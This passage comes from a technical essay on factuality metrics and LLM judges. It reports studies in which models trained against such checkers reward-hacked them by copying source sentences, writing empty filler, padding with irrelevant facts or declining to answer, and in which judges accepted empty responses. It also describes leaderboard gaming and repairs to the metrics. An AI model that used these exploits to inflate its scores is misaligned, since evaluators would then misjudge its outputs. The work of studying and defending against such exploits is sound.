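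Judges not used in training also accepted more of the model's wrong answers afterwards. A Gemma judge accepted 76 per cent before training and 92 per cent after. When judges from three model families all had to agree, the share accepted still rose from 44 to 55 per cent. Requiring two metrics to agree, as Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson do, therefore helps only to the extent that the metrics have different weaknesses.

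Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without reasoning. When the model could reason, its accuracy was 84 per cent and the judge overstated it by only about nine points. The judge didn't overstate accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When Zhou repeated the arithmetic experiment with a Gemma model, three of five runs showed the effect.

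### What models learn from factuality scores

*X-FACTOR* (Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of optimising summaries for factuality metrics. It sampled several summaries of each article, kept the one that a given metric scored highest, and scored the kept summaries with other metrics. On one-sentence BBC summaries, choosing by FactCC raised the average FactCC score from 32.6 to 45.1, but SummaC only from 22.9 to 23.0. On longer news summaries, the FactCC score rose from 42.5 to 65.1 and SummaC from 38.2 to 42.4.

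Chaudhury and colleagues set aside the scores from the metric used for selection because they are biased. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores always raises that score, even if the metric has no exploitable weakness. The small gains on the other metrics show that most of the improvement was specific to FactCC on the BBC summaries. They don't show whether the kept summaries were more accurate, since nobody labelled them and the metrics may share weaknesses.

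Training can go much further than choosing among a few samples. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences in the answer that a MiniCheck model judged supported. They trained the model with no safeguard, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and with a penalty for copying. In the table, "empty" sentences are those the checker accepts when it sees only the question, such as "The song was released" for a question about a song. "Exact match" measures whether the answer contains the expected facts. All columns except word count are percentages.

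| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Reward and drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| Reward and copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

With the reward alone, the model copied more and wrote much less. Copying pays because copied sentences are nearly always supported. If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the support rates of copied sentences and of those the model writes itself, the reward is

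$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

Before training, the checker rejected the model's own sentences 3.7 times as often as copied ones, so $R$ rises with $\rho$ even if the model gets no better at writing supported sentences. The penalty for copying stopped it, but the model then wrote empty sentences and declined to answer most questions.

These outputs resemble two of Ramprasad and Wallace's edits, the added source sentence and the filler phrases. A critic who had run only those edits could have predicted both results.

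The metric may have scored the trained outputs correctly. In a related dataset, human annotators labelled only 1.9 per cent of copied sentences as unsupported, against 12.2 per cent of other sentences. A copied sentence deserves its high consistency score, and "The song was released" may deserve one too. The problem is that the share of supported sentences is only part of what makes an answer good. This kind of reward hacking would occur even with a perfect consistency metric, so it isn't evidence that the metric misjudges unusual text.

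Training can also produce answers with off-topic facts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from VeriScore, which extracts the checkable claims from an answer and looks for support in web search results. Rewarding only the share of supported claims raised that share from 45.0 to 69.7 per cent, but an LLM judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 43.5 per cent of the time. Adding a reward for the number of supported claims raised the share to 74.5 per cent and lowered the preference rate to 36.9 per cent. In an early experiment, the model answered a question about who Leon Wildes is by saying that he is an immigration attorney, then listing many correct facts about immigration law. When the researchers added a reward for relevance and dropped the one for the number of claims, the preference rate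 was 54.4 per cent and the share of supported claims was still 68.1 per cent.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this method and four others. In their version, the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which creates an incentive to pad. Yet their trained model's biographies contained about 1.1 such claims on average, against 1.4 for the untrained model. They trained for only a tenth as long as the original, which may explain why padding didn't increase. An incentive to pad therefore doesn't prove that a given training run will produce it.

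### Leaderboard entries

A leaderboard can change the use distribution even if no developer trains on its metric. Developers try different prompts, settings and model versions, and submit whichever scores best. Part of the gain is luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions on 1,000 summaries each, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the versions' sampling errors are independent. The best version will score about 0.018 above the true average, which could be enough to gain a place or two, but that advantage would disappear on new documents.

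An advantage from style would persist on any set of documents. For example, if one prompt makes the model copy more from the source, and the metric favours copying, that version will keep its lead. The developer may never learn why it won. Other developers can then adopt the prompt, and the leaderboard will move towards copying even though nobody intended to game it.

Refusals can have a similar effect. Amatya and colleagues found that a training method called FLAME raised a model's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 18.1 to 21.5 per cent by making it decline more questions. Its accuracy over all questions fell from 3.4 to 3.2 per cent. Another method, FAITH, had the highest share of supported claims on biographies, but its answers contained 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 12 for the untrained model. A leaderboard that reported only accuracy on attempted questions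 or the share of supported claims would have ranked these models above the one they started from.

Some evidence comes from public programming leaderboards. Zhang cites Rajan's audit of 134 submissions, which found inflated pass rates on tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions. The audit is observational, so it can't show whether developers had tuned their systems to the weak tests.

A developer is unlikely to arrive by accident at a system that gives every prompt the same uninformative response, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, but someone could build one deliberately to game the metric. Whether such entries matter depends on who can submit and whether anyone reads the outputs.

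### When the pressure is absent or misses the error

This pressure is absent when someone uses a metric once, on outputs that nobody has tuned to it. If a hospital buys a summariser and scores last year's summaries to estimate how many contain errors, its scoring can't have influenced how they were written. The out-of-distribution objection still applies there, provided the developer didn't train the summariser against the same metric or a similar one, which Zhou's transfer results give reason to ask about. Weak pressure returns once the hospital uses the scores to choose between prompts.

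The room for inflation is also limited. Zhou points out that a yes-or-no metric can overstate the share of consistent summaries by at most the share that are inconsistent. If 95 per cent of a system's summaries are consistent, the most it can add is five points. This limit is reassuring only as long as training does not reduce accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' run, the model stopped answering questions, which created almost unlimited room for inflation.

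Zhang's main experiment shows that training against a flawed checker can do little harm. Five pairs of runs trained a small model to solve the same 250 programming tasks. One run in each pair used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 100 stricter ones. The original tests rewarded some wrong programs, which inflated the measured reward by 8.4 points. But the share of rewarded programs that were wrong didn't grow over 400 steps. On new tasks, the models trained on the strict tests did only 0.2 points better, with an upper bound of 0.75. The untrained model already made the same errors, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to favor them. The models were small and the runs short, so this may not hold for longer training.

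An experimenter can estimate whether the summariser would produce a particular phrase during training. A run that samples eight summaries for each of 10,000 sources produces 80,000 outputs. If the summariser writes the phrase once in 10,000 summaries, the phrase will appear about eight times and can be rewarded. If it writes the phrase once in 10 million, the chance of the phrase appearing is under 1 per cent. The experimenter can estimate such low rates without sampling millions of summaries, by computing the probability the summariser assigns to the phrase after each summary. The estimate applies only to the starting model, though. Training might first favour sentences that mention "the summary" and later lead the summariser to produce the full phrase.

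A best-of-N test can find errors that nobody has thought of. The experimenter samples 64 summaries per source, selects the one the metric scores highest among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64, and has people rate the selected summaries. If the metric's scores keep rising while the human ratings stay flat or fall, selection is favoring outputs that the metric overrates, and training probably would too. In a similar audit before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the strict ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with how often wrong programs later earned rewards on each task.

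*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures a checker's "selection error", which is how often it picks the worse of two texts. This was 21 per cent for a checker that couldn't detect padding. Manipulation experiments could measure selection error for a factuality metric using pairs of original and altered summaries, but the result would depend on which alterations the experimenter chose, whereas best-of-N uses texts the model actually writes.

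| Altered output | Likely effect of optimising for the score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied from the source | More common | Pham and colleagues saw the share of copied words nearly double |
| Sentences with almost no content | More common, especially if something discourages copying | Pham and colleagues' run with a copy penalty |
| "The document discusses" as the whole summary | Possible, since the model only has to stop early | Zhao and colleagues' run is a close parallel |
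| A sentence vouching for the summary's accuracy | Unknown; depends on how often the summariser writes anything similar | No training result |
| Rewording with negations, which lowers the score | Less common | No training result |

The last row differs from the others because the metric underrates these outputs. Training a summariser to score well on such a metric would discourage it from using the word "not", even where an accurate summary needs it. The metric would then make fewer errors on negations in use, and its measured accuracy might improve, even though the summaries would leave out statements about what didn't happen.

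## Repairing the metric, limiting its use and reporting the result

An evaluator who finds that a metric overrates filler or underrates paraphrases can restrict the metric's use or change how it scores. Restricting its use takes less work and has an immediate effect, but leaves the errors in place. Changing how it scores can remove them, but it produces a new metric that needs its own validation.

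### Writing a scope statement

The easiest option is to write down which texts and uses the scores are good for. The example below uses an invented summarisation metric and invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Metric M 2.1 with default settings; averages sentence scores |
| Meaning of the score | Average support for the summary's sentences. A high score doesn't mean that the source supports every sentence |
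| Sources | English news articles and company reports of 200 to 3,000 words |
| Outputs | Summaries of one to six complete sentences, written by a language model |
| Excluded outputs | Refusals, fragments, and summaries with sentences about the summary itself. The program returns "no score" for these |
| Excluded uses | Rewarding a model in training; choosing the best of more than four samples |
| Evidence | 1,200 labelled summaries from six models; balanced accuracy of 78 per cent on news and 71 on reports |
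| Known errors within the scope | Rewording a sentence with a negation lowers its score by 0.12 on average |
| Next review | In six months, or when users adopt a new summariser |

Negation appears under known errors because ordinary summaries need the word "not". A metric for summaries can't sensibly exclude summaries that contain it, so the metric's developers have to disclose the error and let users decide whether it is acceptable for their use.

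The exclusions should be ones that a program can check. "Honest attempts at a summary" fails this test, while "complete sentences" passes it.

The scope statement for an LLM judge needs different entries. Ramprasad and Wallace tested ChatGPT-DA on Wikipedia articles that other researchers had rewritten to contain false claims. It scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2 per cent of cases with ordinary articles, and in 3.1 per cent with the rewritten articles, where the unsupported summary was true in the real world. The statement should therefore include warnings about fiction, recent changes and disputed claims, even though most of the filler had little effect on the judge's scores.

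The main argument against scope statements is that they don't make scores more accurate. A broad label such as "English news" may also overstate the range of texts the metric works on. I still think every metric should have a scope statement, because without one nobody can tell whether a failed test refutes anything the developers claimed.

### Screening outputs before scoring

FACTS Grounding, a public leaderboard for answers based on a document, screens for evasive responses. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the leaderboard to test whether responses are accurate and also detailed enough to satisfy the user.

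*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Three LLM judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) each decide whether the document supports every claim in the response that needs support. They also decide whether the response sufficiently addresses the request. If all three find that it doesn't, the response is "ineligible" and counts as inaccurate, even if every claim in it is supported. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the response says only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue.

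Screening lowered the average scores of the nine models tested by 0.4 to 2.9 points, although Jacovi and colleagues describe the reduction as 1 to 5 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8 to 82.9 and lost first place to an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from 85.6 to 83.6. The two models' scores were within the margin of error both before and after screening, so the swap isn't evidence that screening corrected the ranking.

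The judges were poor at recognising evasive responses. On 450 labelled responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63 per cent of the ineligible ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74 per cent and GPT-4o 81 per cent. This reading assumes that the published miss rates refer to ineligible responses. If they referred to eligible ones, the judges would have disqualified most good responses, and the leaderboard scores would have fallen much further than they did.

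A response is disqualified only if all three judges agree, so the screen can't have caught more than 19 per cent of the ineligible responses, the share GPT-4o caught alone. It also can't have wrongly disqualified more than 5 per cent of the eligible ones. The rule is reasonable for Jacovi and colleagues' purpose, which was to remove only the worst responses. It would be a weak defence against someone who submitted evasive responses on purpose, though there is no known case of this among the nine models.

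Google DeepMind (2025) announced a second version on 9 December 2025, as part of a larger set of benchmarks. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the requests and the treatment of ineligible responses, but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The top score was 74.2, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 83.6 in the first version, but the scores aren't comparable because both the models and the judges had changed. The published precision and recall on 320 labelled responses imply that GPT-5 caught about two-thirds of those with unsupported claims, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about half.

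This kind of screen can catch "The document discusses" as a complete output, but not at the end of a real summary, because the padded summary still answers the request. An evaluator could reject any output that mentions "the summary", but that would also remove an honest note such as "This summary leaves out the appendix". A perplexity filter isn't a good substitute, since filler can be more predictable than normal prose.

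Screened outputs should count as failures. If a leaderboard dropped them, a system could raise its score by avoiding hard documents, much as the model trained with FLAME raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted by declining to answer more questions.

### Retraining on bad examples

Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge to reject empty responses such as "Thought process:". They sampled 20,000 examples from an existing training set of 160,000 and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution for each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually announces a plan without carrying it out, and labelled it as wrong. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the original 160,000 examples plus these 20,000.

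The retrained judge accepted none of the ten empty test responses on a set of questions from many subjects. On a harder set of general reasoning questions, it accepted "Thought process:" 2.0 per cent of the time and a lone colon 2.9 per cent of the time. A larger version, built on a 32-billion-parameter model, still accepted a lone comma 5.1 per cent of the time on that set. On 500 responses that people had also judged, the smaller version's chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.90, so training it to reject empty responses hadn't made it reject good ones in large numbers.

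The added fragments account for only part of the improvement. Other researchers had already trained the same base model on the 160,000 examples alone. On the general reasoning questions, the rate for "Thought process:" was 20.3 per cent for the base model, 10.9 per cent after that training, and 2.0 per cent when the fragments were included.

Some evidence suggests that retraining widened the range of texts the judge can handle, rather than only fixing known cases. None of the ten test responses was among the fragments added to the training data, and several were punctuation marks or single words in other languages, which look nothing like the English sentences in that data. But none of the test responses contained an answer. Zhao and colleagues trained only on opening phrases, and they leave phrases from the end of a solution, such as signs of self-checking, to future work. A wrong answer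 followed by a reassuring sentence may still fool the judge, and this case is closer to a padded summary than a response with no answer is.

A factuality metric retrained in this way may learn to reject the filler itself if every training summary with filler is labelled inconsistent. It would then mark down correct summaries that contain the filler. It is safer to add each filler phrase to both the flawed and the corrected version of the same summary, so that the phrase doesn't predict the label.

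To test whether such training has widened the metric's range, an experimenter can hold out a whole family of edits from training. For example, the metric could be trained on sentences about the summary and then tested on platitudes and fragments. If errors decrease only on the family used in training, the retraining was a narrow fix. That may be enough for a leaderboard where one trick is in use, but it offers little protection when a model is trained against the metric, because the model can learn another trick.

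Ramprasad and Wallace recommend benchmarks that would help with this. Each source would come with several versions of a summary, some containing errors of different severity and others benign edits. Developers would have to keep some sources and some types of edit out of training, or the benchmark would soon measure only how well metrics had learned it.

### Scoring rules under which filler earns nothing

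Retraining is meant to lower the score a metric gives to filler. The alternative is to combine scores so that filler brings no benefit, whatever score it gets.

FACTS Grounding does this for filler at the end of a response. The instructions for two of the original judges had a separate label for sentences that need no support, such as greetings and disclaimers. Adding these sentences can't make up for an unsupported claim, because one such claim makes the whole response inaccurate. A response with only these sentences would pass, so the rule works only together with the screen for evasive responses.

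A metric that scores sentences from 0 to 1 can get the same effect by reporting the lowest score in place of the average. For sentence scores $s_1,\dots,s_N$ and a filler score $f$,

$$\min(s_1,\dots,s_N,f)\le\min(s_1,\dots,s_N),$$

so adding a sentence never raises the result. This also removes the reward for adding a sentence copied from the source. The price is that one false alarm ruins a good summary. If a metric wrongly rejects 5 per cent of supported sentences, independently of one another, a fully supported summary of ten sentences passes only 60 per cent of the time. The metric may also agree less well with existing human labels, which often follow a summary's average sentence more closely than its worst one.

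Metrics such as FActScore split a text into small claims and report the share that a reference source supports. A biography of Joe Biden that repeated ten times that he is human would therefore get a perfect FActScore. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, Core, that still reports this share but leaves out trivial and repeated claims.

To use Core, someone first lists claims that are true of almost anything in the domain. For biographies, the list might say that the subject exists, breathes and is famous. A language model estimates how probable each claim $c$ in the text is, given each listed claim $h$, and the claim's weight is

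$$w(c)=\min_h\big[-\log p(c\mid h)\big].$$

A claim with a probability of 0.98 gets a weight of 0.02, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 4.6. The program then leaves out claims that follow from the list. From the rest, it selects the set with the greatest total weight, subject to the rule that no claim in the set follows from another. The score is the share of selected claims that the source supports.

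To test Core, Jiang and colleagues trained the model Mistral-7B to write biographies that were either uninformative or repetitive.

| Biographies | FActScore (%) | FActScore with Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Uninformative | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |

With Core, the normal biographies scored highest again, though their score fell by about four points. The drop was larger for normal medical answers scored by another metric, SAFE, which fell from 83.4 to 71.3 per cent. Some of that drop may be appropriate, since ordinary answers contain trivial claims too. Jiang and colleagues checked that the scores moved in the intended direction, but didn't compare them with human ratings, which they consider hard to collect reliably for this property.

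For summaries, the list could include "The document discusses something" and "The summary agrees with the document". Core would then also discount other wordings that follow from these. It can't discount a kind of filler that the list's author never thought of, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it stops every form of gaming. It would still give full credit for a source sentence added to the summary, because that sentence is informative, new and supported.

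Ramprasad and Wallace suggest weighting claims by salience, so that the source's core content counts for more in the score. They don't say how to calculate salience. The obvious method, weighting each claim by its salience in the source, has a serious flaw because an invented claim isn't in the source and would get zero weight. A made-up drug dose would then have no effect on a medical summary's score.

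One way round this is to let salience limit the credit for supported claims while every unsupported claim counts in full. If the supported claims have salience $a_i$ between 0 and 1, and $U$ claims are unsupported, the score could be

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i a_i+U}.$$

A summary with two central claims and one invented one scores 0.67. Adding filler with a salience of zero doesn't change the score, and adding a copied sentence with a salience of 0.1 raises it only to 0.68. But the metric would then depend on a second model to estimate salience, which will make its own errors.

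FACTS Multimodal, a benchmark for questions about images, requires coverage instead. People wrote a list of essential facts for each of about 1,500 questions. Cheng and colleagues count a response as accurate only if it covers those facts and contradicts nothing on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. A response made up of filler therefore fails. Requiring coverage also changes the ranking of models. GPT-5 mini avoided contradictions most often, in 65.1 per cent of responses, but came fifth when responses also had to cover the essential facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from fifth to first. However, someone has to write the facts for every question, so this method can't score a summary of a new document until someone has written a list for it.

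### Abstaining or sending the output to a person

A metric can also withhold its score when its confidence is low. Several recent methods for LLM judges do this with a statistical guarantee. The evaluator labels a calibration set and tries different confidence thresholds. For each threshold, the evaluator counts the outputs the judge would score and the errors among those scores, then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. If the judge scores 200 outputs and gets 10 wrong, the observed error rate is 5 per cent and the upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 8 per cent. That threshold would meet a target error rate of 10 per cent but not one of 5 per cent.

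In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) start with a cheap language model as the judge and pass uncertain cases to stronger models. On pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, they aimed for 90 per cent agreement with people about which summary was better. The judges gave a verdict on 56 per cent of the pairs and abstained on the rest. They met the target in 91 per cent of 1,000 random splits of the data, while GPT-4 never met it when it had to judge every pair.

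*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) also compares pairs, and shows each pair to the judge in both orders to reduce the effect of position. Actual error rates were just under the target of 10 per cent, but a 7-billion-parameter judge could accept only a quarter of the comparisons on one benchmark.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proposes a method closer to factuality scoring, because the judge decides whether a single answer is correct. If the judge is unsure, it searches the web and tries again before abstaining. The paper's theorem covers thresholds chosen in advance, but its main procedure searches many pairs of thresholds for the best one. The paper also reports a stricter variant that corrects for this search. In the main experiments, a language model labelled each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference, so the error rates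 measure disagreement with that model, not with people.

Other methods give a range of scores or a shortlist of responses. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds an interval around a judge's numeric score, which suits factuality metrics better than a choice between two outputs. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) uses the width of a set of plausible scores to indicate whether to trust the judge on a particular item. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), the judge narrows several responses to a shortlist, then names a winner only if it can certify the choice.

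All the guarantees depend on the calibration cases resembling the later ones. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), which concerns choices between chatbot replies, lists this dependence as a limitation. Some of the methods assume independent draws from one distribution. Others require only "exchangeability", which means that reordering the combined calibration and later cases wouldn't change the probability of the whole sequence.

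| Method | What it guarantees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | With high probability, accepted choices agree with people at the target rate | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Badshah and colleagues, SCOPE | Errors among accepted choices stay at or below the target on average | Exchangeability |
| Badshah and colleagues, web search | For thresholds fixed in advance, a bound on the error rate that holds with high probability | Independent draws from one distribution |
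| *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* | The interval contains the true score at a chosen rate | Exchangeability, the standard condition for this kind of interval |

Researchers often call such methods "distribution-free" because they work whatever the shape of the distribution, but the distribution still has to stay the same between calibration and use. Their guarantees therefore don't answer the out-of-distribution objection, because the objector says that a manipulation experiment violates this assumption.

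Confident errors are the main danger. Suppose a metric accepts 60 per cent of ordinary outputs and is wrong on 10 per cent of those, as its guarantee allows. Later, a tenth of all outputs are filler, and the metric confidently accepts 95 per cent of these and is wrong each time. The error rate among accepted outputs is then

$$\frac{0.9\times0.6\times0.1+0.1\times0.95}{0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.95}\approx 23\%.$$

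This is a realistic worry, since MiniCheck gave "The document discusses" a score of 0.98. Adding filler to the calibration set at the right frequency would restore the guarantee, but only on average across outputs. If filler made up 1 per cent of accepted outputs, the metric could be wrong about all of it and still meet a 10 per cent error target.

Published tests under changed conditions are encouraging, but the changes were mild. Jung and colleagues calibrated on replies from some chat models and tested on replies from others, and their method still met its targets more than 90 per cent of the time. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months, when many of the retrieved pages had changed, and errors stayed below the target. Neither test included outputs written to fool the judge. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that "strategic model behaviors" may weaken SCOPE's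 guarantee.

*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control* suggests monitoring the thresholds and recalibrating when they drift. Recalibrating takes little computation, but new kinds of output need new human labels, which are expensive.

Abstention can also distort a leaderboard. With a 20 per cent error target, one of Badshah and colleagues' judges gave verdicts on 86 per cent of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to a set of multi-step questions, but on only 53 per cent of a stronger model's. Averaging only the judged answers would compare the two models on different sets of questions. People should label the remaining answers, or the leaderboard should report the range of scores each model could get depending on whether those answers are correct.

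If a metric abstained on 44 per cent of 10,000 summaries and each check took five minutes, human review would take about 370 hours. The experiments with web search left out the cases on which the judge abstained. Reviewers should also check a random sample of accepted outputs, because otherwise they would never see the metric's confident errors.

### What each combination of results supports

The table applies when people have checked the edits and the metric's errors are large. "No" in the second column means the experimenter looked at enough unaltered outputs to notice a similar error and found none. "No" in the third column means a best-of-N test or a training run didn't produce such outputs. This "no" is weaker evidence than a "yes".

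| Edited texts unusual? | Same error on unaltered text? | Produced by training or selection? | What one may conclude | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Either | The metric misjudges ordinary outputs, and the objection fails | Retrain it, or disclose the error and stop relying on scores it affects |
| No | No | Either | Nothing yet; the edit may have changed something that nobody measured | Recheck the labels and distances |
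| Yes | Yes | No | The unusual wording isn't needed for the error | Treat it as an error on ordinary outputs |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Current scores are unreliable, and training will probably make them worse | Repair the metric before any further use |
| Yes | No | Yes | Scores for outputs that nobody has optimised may still be sound, but people and models can exploit the metric | Don't use it as a reward; on a leaderboard, add a screen or change the scoring rule |
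| Yes | No | No | The error is real but seems to have little effect at present | Put it in the scope statement and test again when the summarisers change |
| Yes | Not tested | Not tested | The metric misjudges these particular texts | Make no claim about rankings |

The out-of-distribution objection has most force in the last two rows. Even there it limits only what a critic can say about ordinary scores.

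### A checklist for authors and reviewers

Authors of a manipulation experiment should:

- give the metric's version and settings, and explain how it combines sentence scores;
- cite what the developers had claimed about its scope before the experiment;
- name the reference distribution and report at least two measures of distance from it;
- explain how each edit should change the correct score, and how many edits people checked;
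- report the average change and the average absolute change, next to the change that real corrections produce;
- report the metric's errors on unaltered outputs with the same feature, or the number of outputs they searched without finding one;
- publish the edited texts and their scores.

Reviewers should:

- name a distribution if they object that the texts fall outside it, and explain why that would excuse the error;
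- reject claims about rankings that come without any estimate of how often systems write such texts;
- ask for results on a type of edit that played no part in the repair, if the authors propose one;
- check what any guarantee assumes about future outputs.
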